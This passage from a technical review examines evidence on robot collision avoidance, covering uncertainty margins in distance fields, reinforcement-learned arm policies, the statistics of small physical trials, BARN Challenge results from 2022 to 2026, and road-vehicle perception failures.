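An independent sensor gives better protection against failing to detect obstacles. For example, an ultrasonic sensor can detect glass because sound bounces off it. *GONet* (2018) demonstrates a camera-based emergency stop for preventing collisions and falls down stairs. It can complement a 2D lidar, whose horizontal scan passes over a downward staircase, so the camera can reveal a danger that even a perfectly working lidar would miss.

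A short-range backup sensor could support a fallback mode in which the robot moves slowly enough to stop within the sensor's range. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a drone flying at 2.7 m/s can stop within 1 m. But with two sensors, a false alarm from either can stop the robot.

The other response is to add a margin to the measured distances. This helps if the sensor gets an obstacle's position slightly wrong, but not if it misses the obstacle.

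### A margin that grows with uncertainty

A distance field gives the distance from any point in space to the nearest obstacle and the direction in which that distance increases fastest, so a controller can steer that way to gain clearance. *Low-Latency Mapless ESDF Queries for MAV Reactive Collision Avoidance* (Freißmuth, Le Gentil and colleagues, 2026) calculates a distance field directly from a drone's last few depth images, using a classical method with no learned policy. The controller plans two seconds ahead and requires at least 50 cm of clearance at each of 20 points along the path.

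Combining several images requires knowing where the drone was when it took each one. An error in this position can make an obstacle appear in the wrong place and leave false free space where it really stands. The software therefore subtracts a margin from the distances in each image:

margin = 4 × (largest standard deviation of the position error in any direction).

The margin is larger for older images. It is also larger for points further from the camera, because a small error in the camera's angle shifts them more. Suppose the position error has a standard deviation of 4 cm and the angle error 0.4°. At 5 m, the angle error shifts a branch by 3.5 cm. The two errors combine to √(4² + 3.5²) ≈ 5.3 cm, which gives a margin of 21 cm.

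In simulated forests built from laser scans, with errors of about this size, the margin cut the collision rate among branches from 38.2% to 21.1%. It made little difference when the errors were half as large or smaller. Among open trunks, which leave more room for error, it helped only when the errors were more than 1.5 times as large.

A fifth of the runs still ended in a collision because the planner used the same faulty position estimate. The margin corrected the distances but not the drone's estimate of where it was going. Similarly, a filter that shares a sensor with the policy can correct the policy's errors but not those of the sensor. The experiment is strong evidence for using a margin when position errors are large and measurable. It does not show that a margin protects against missing returns, and removing the depth camera's simulated noise changed the collision rates by less than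 two percentage points.

With accurate positions and no depth noise, the drone collided in 0.4% of runs among branches. It reached the far side in 47.1% and stopped safely in the rest, often because the straight route was impassable. This controller treats unseen space as occupied, so stopping is normal.

Added delay also made runs fail more often. Among trunks, an extra 50 milliseconds lowered the share of runs that reached the goal from 97.7% to 78.4%, mostly because the robot stopped. With 300 milliseconds of added delay, 7.2% of runs ended in a collision. A detector or filter that adds half a second of delay to be more reliable could therefore lose much of its benefit at these speeds, up to 9 m/s.

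### A policy that reads a distance field

Freißmuth and colleagues suggest using their distance field in a safety filter beneath a learned policy, but did not test this. A policy can also take the distances as input. Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot arm in *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*. They used PPO to train the policy on the distance to the nearest obstacle and the direction away from it, measured either at the hand alone or at the hand and four other points on the arm.

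Some versions also received guidance during training, a reward for moving in a direction that combined approaching the goal with avoiding the nearest obstacle. The table shows how often the arm reached its goal without a collision, over 100 simulated trials with ten obstacles.

| Policy's information about obstacles | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact centre of every obstacle | 35% | 64% |
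| Distance field at the hand | 62% | 75% |
| Distance field at the hand and four other points | 56% | 78% |

The policies using the distance field did better than those given the exact obstacle positions, probably because the field gives the clearance directly. In ten real trials with two fixed obstacles, the policies with all five measurement points succeeded 70% of the time. They had trained on exact simulated distances but used distances calculated from a depth camera in the real trials, so the sensor shift was real. Ten trials are too few for a precise success rate, and the real task had fewer obstacles than the simulated one.

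A distance means the same thing whichever sensor measures it, so a policy that reads distances should be easier to move to a new camera or lidar than one that reads a latent vector. Ikeshima and colleagues did not compare the two. Their policy does not have to maintain a fixed minimum clearance, unlike Freißmuth and colleagues' controller. It also depends on a complete distance field, and some of the arm's collisions happened because the single camera could not see behind the obstacles.

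## What do trials on physical robots and vehicles show?

A physical trial exposes a policy to real sensor errors, motors and delays at the same time. It can show that a design works on a real robot, but rarely which part of the design made it work. Most published trials are also too short to measure how often the robot crashes.

### What a few runs can establish

Suppose a robot fails in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. It then completes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

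p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Comparing two systems with similar failure rates takes far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each system needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

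Two of the collision rates Larsen and colleagues measured, in 100 simulated runs each, were 4% and 5%. Telling those rates apart in physical trials would take about 6,700 runs per system, or about 450 hours for both systems at two minutes a run. Small physical trials can reveal only large differences, such as a 50% success rate versus a 90% one, which takes about 20 runs per system to detect.

These formulas assume independent runs. Ten runs on one course share the same arrangement of obstacles, so they give little evidence of how the robot would do on another course.

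Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar's small drone hit a cylinder in one of three flights. That single crash was enough to reveal a blind spot, which would exist no matter how many later flights succeeded.

### Published deployments of learned policies

The table lists six physical deployments of policies trained by reinforcement learning to avoid obstacles.

| Study | Runs | Sensor condition | Comparison system | Failures of the learned policy |
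|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and Alexis, drone | 3 | Ordinary depth noise | None | 0 |
| Sawant and colleagues, drone | 7 | Infrared projector switched off | None | 0 |
| Foo and colleagues, legged robot with wheels | Not stated | Rear 120° of the lidar scan masked | None | Not stated |
| Jin and colleagues, legged robot | Not stated | Robot blind to obstacles | Classical planner, which got stuck | Not stated |
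| Hoeller and colleagues, legged robot | Not stated | Ordinary depth noise | End-to-end policies, which never reached the goal | Not stated |
| *IPAPRec*, wheeled robot | 7 | Ordinary lidar readings | Policy using raw distances, which failed all 7 | 0 |

In two of the six tests, researchers deliberately degraded the robot's perception. Sawant and colleagues switched off part of the depth camera, and Jin and colleagues hid the obstacles from the robot. Foo and colleagues also masked part of the scan, but only because a box blocked the lidar's view. Joshi and colleagues, whose study is not in the table, deliberately added errors to a real drone's position estimate, which is a different fault from failing to see an obstacle.

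Only Jin and colleagues compared a learned policy with a classical planner under a deliberate fault. In their laboratory, the learned policy bumped into a hidden obstacle and then stepped around it, whether the contact was on the robot's body, thigh or leg. The planner always got stuck in front of hidden obstacles. A few runs are enough to establish a difference this clear, but the comparison doesn't show that learning was responsible, because only the learned policy could sense contact.

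Only two of Kulkarni and Alexis's three successful flights tested whether the drone could steer between obstacles. In the other, it was free to climb and flew over all of them. Two successes leave a failure rate of up to 78% possible. The course was denser than the training rooms, and the researchers took the sensible precaution of lowering the drone's top speed from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s for these flights. The result may not hold at the original speed.

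### The BARN Challenge

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge, held every year since 2022 at the robotics conference ICRA, lets learned and classical systems compete on the same physical courses. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the wheeled robot that every team programs, which has a 2D lidar with a 270° view and a top speed of 2 m/s. The robot must drive between cardboard boxes with only a few centimetres to spare.

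Teams first qualify in simulation, with ten runs on each of 50 courses they have not seen. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores

T₀ / clip( T, k·T₀, 8·T₀ ),

where T is the time taken and T₀ is the time the shortest path would take at top speed. The organisers set k to 4 at first and lowered it to 2 in 2024 to reward faster driving. This raised the maximum score from 0.25 to 0.5.

The finals use three physical courses. Each team gets five timed runs per course, and its best three on each course count, so its score is based on nine runs. The table shows the highest-placed system of each type.

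| Year | Best learned system | Result | Best classical system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | DRL-VO, reinforcement learning | 2 of 9 | UT Austin | 8 of 9 |
| 2023 | INVENTEC, based on a learned planner | Second place | KUL+FM | First place |
| 2024 | LiCS-KI, imitation learning | 6 of 9 | MLDA_EEE | 5 of 9 |
| 2025 | None in the final | – | RRSL | 7 of 9 |
| 2026 | None in the final | – | IN2BOT | 7 of 9 |

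The lidar works normally in all these tests, so the contest measures how well systems transfer from simulation to a real robot, but not how well they perform with a damaged sensor.

### Reinforcement learning in the 2022 final

A team from Temple University trained DRL-VO with PPO in a simulated lobby with 34 moving pedestrians. The policy receives the last half second of lidar scans, arranged as an 80 × 80 map, and a nearby point on the planned route. It also receives maps of pedestrian movement, which the team set to zero for the contest because there were no pedestrians.

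DRL-VO won the simulation round with a score of 0.2415. Each run can score at most 0.25, so it must have succeeded in at least 96.6% of runs. In the physical final, it often hit the boxes and finished last of the three teams.

The Temple team gave two reasons. The physical courses were all very tight, while the simulated ones included open spaces. The policy had also learned on a smaller robot, and most of its collisions were grazes along the side. If the robot's extra width was the main problem, better lidar readings would not have helped, because the policy had learned to leave too little room. But width can't fully explain the result, because DRL-VO had done well with the full-sized robot in the simulation round.

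The classical systems also had trouble moving from simulation to a real robot, although Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a generalisation gap for reinforcement learning. The organisers had planned to run each team's simulation software unchanged, but none of the three systems could finish a run without a collision. The organisers then gave the teams 30 minutes before each course to make adjustments.

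The classical systems were much easier to adjust. The UT Austin team spent about 20 minutes of each 30-minute session tuning parameters, then made its safe runs. The Temple team could not retrain its policy at the venue, so it added a rule that turned the robot towards open space when an obstacle came too close. This helped in some places, but the team found no setting that worked for a whole course. The gap between eight successes and two therefore partly reflects how quickly engineers could adjust each system.

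The 2023 winner, KUL+FM, was also a classical system and finished all three courses. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023), the report on that contest, describes progress towards systems that work in many settings without adjustment. Many teams still struggled in extreme clutter and at higher speeds.

### Imitation learning in the 2024 final

LiCS-KI, which used imitation learning, was the first learned system to win the physical final. In *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe how the LiCS-KI network learned to copy the commands of KUL+FM, the classical system that had won the year before. The LiCS-KI team added random noise to the commands during the demonstrations, so the robot encountered a wider range of situations and the network learned to respond to them.

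On the real robot, the team added a safety filter that checked for obstacles in the area the robot was about to cross. If there were any, the robot slowed down, turned on the spot or reversed. The team used the filter in every physical run but not in the simulation round, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the win.

LiCS-KI completed all ten runs on the first two courses and failed all five on the third, for an overall success rate of 67%. Because the outcome never varied within a course, these 15 runs on three courses provide much less information than runs on 15 different courses would.

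AIMS, a classical system, did the reverse, failing every run on the second course but completing three of five on the third. Xiao and colleagues suspect a software error caused by sensor data of the wrong size. If they are right, this is an example on a physical robot of the risk in feeding 180 lidar readings to software that expects 360, although AIMS has no learned policy.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that there was no significant gap between simulation and reality that year, because LiCS-KI won both rounds and was the fastest in the final. This supports the idea that the best system in simulation can also be the best on a real robot, but it doesn't show that systems succeed as often on real robots as in simulation. LiCS-KI must have succeeded in at least 95% of its simulated runs to score 0.4762, and EIT-NUS, which came third in simulation, failed all 15 of its physical runs. The organisers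 had also made the physical courses harder than the year before, so the drop in success rates doesn't measure only the effect of real sensors and motors.

### Classical finalists in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, simulation scores predicted the results of the final poorly. RRSL won after placing seventh of nine in simulation, while RobotiXX, which had placed second in simulation, had only three counted successes in the final. RRSL chose the robot's speed and turning rate using fuzzy logic, a set of hand-designed rules for combining imprecise information.

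Xiao, Xu and colleagues report that the first course of the 2025 contest allowed no tuning. RRSL completed all five of its runs there, and the other three teams failed all 15 of theirs. The rules had changed so that touching a box counted as a collision only if the box moved, and RRSL touched boxes without moving them in two of its five runs. Some of DRL-VO's light grazes in 2022 might not have counted as failures under this rule, so results from different years are not directly comparable.

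The LiCS-KI team switched to reinforcement learning for 2025, hoping that it would transfer better to the real robot. The team's simulation score was 0.4611, slightly lower than the year before. The team member who had travelled to the contest fell ill, so the team never ran its policy on the physical courses, which would have provided a useful comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning.

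By 2026, the best simulation scores were close to the maximum. IN2BOT scored 0.4975 out of 0.5, which requires success in at least 99.5% of runs. It also won the physical final, but failed most of its attempts there. Xiao, Xu and colleagues report that each team in the 2026 contest had six attempts per course: one "cold" attempt without tuning and five timed runs.

| Team | Simulation score | Successes in all 18 attempts | Official result |
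|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7 | 7 of 9 |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 7 | 5 of 9 |
| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3 | 3 of 9 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0 | 0 of 9 |

The top two teams, IN2BOT and EW-Glab, had the same number of successful attempts. EW-Glab placed second because only three of its five successes on one course counted. It also lost its wireless connection for most of its session on the third course, while IN2BOT had no interruptions there. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence that one system was safer.

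Only one of the 12 cold attempts succeeded. This is a serious problem for use outside a contest, where an engineer can't adjust a delivery robot for every new corridor. IN2BOT also took about five times as long, on average, as a person steering the robot remotely.

Xiao and colleagues think classical systems keep winning because their behaviour is robust and easier to explain, check and debug, and above all because engineers can tune them. The results are consistent with this explanation, especially the point about tuning. The results do not show that classical systems would beat a current learned policy, since no learned system competed in the last two finals. Doing well on the courses also requires very precise driving among fixed obstacles, so a system that does well on them may not be the best at avoiding people or driving with a dirty lidar.

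### Underground field tests

The earlier DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, tested robots under harsher conditions. Teams sent them to explore tunnels, caves and underground city structures, where darkness, dust and smoke could interfere with cameras and lidar.

Kulkarni and Alexis cite the contest to support their decision to build a drone that flies without a map. Jin and colleagues cite one team's work in it as an example of how well classical local planners can guide legged robots. These views are compatible, because a planner can work very well with an accurate map and still fail when dust or a missing obstacle makes the map wrong.

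The contest is mainly of historical interest as evidence about learned collision avoidance. Each team chose its own robots, sensors and software, so a team's score could not isolate the effect of a learned policy. A robot could also lose points for getting lost or losing radio contact, even if it never hit anything.

### Road vehicles

Cars cover far more distance than research robots, so they can reveal rarer failures. But most of the evidence from cars concerns complete driving systems, or object-recognition networks trained by supervised learning, rather than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

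In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles equipped with Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras. The agency had identified four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It set out to assess whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, as a robot with a fault detector and a fallback must also do.

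Four crashes are enough to justify an investigation, but calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven in poor visibility with the system on. A fair comparison with human drivers would require their crash rate in the same conditions, since fog and glare make driving more dangerous for people too.

### Does detection accuracy predict collisions?

Tests of road perception often measure how many objects a network detects. Two networks with the same detection rate can differ greatly in how often they would cause a crash.

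Suppose two networks each detect pedestrians 90% of the time, on average. The first misses each pedestrian in a random 10% of camera frames. The chance that it misses someone in ten frames in a row is one in ten billion, so the car will almost certainly have time to react. The second detects nine out of ten pedestrians in every frame but never detects the tenth, perhaps because that person is wearing dark clothing. The car could hit that person even though the average detection rate is the same.

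The position of a missed object also matters. Missing a parked car on the other side of the road may have no effect, while missing a child directly ahead could be fatal. A detection score that counts both equally does not reflect this difference.

In the RobustNav tests described earlier, one camera fault did the most harm to object recognition and a different one did the most harm to navigation. This is good evidence against using a drop in recognition accuracy as a substitute for testing the whole robot. It does not directly show whether missed detections cause crashes, because the recognition and navigation networks had different tasks and a collision did not end a run.
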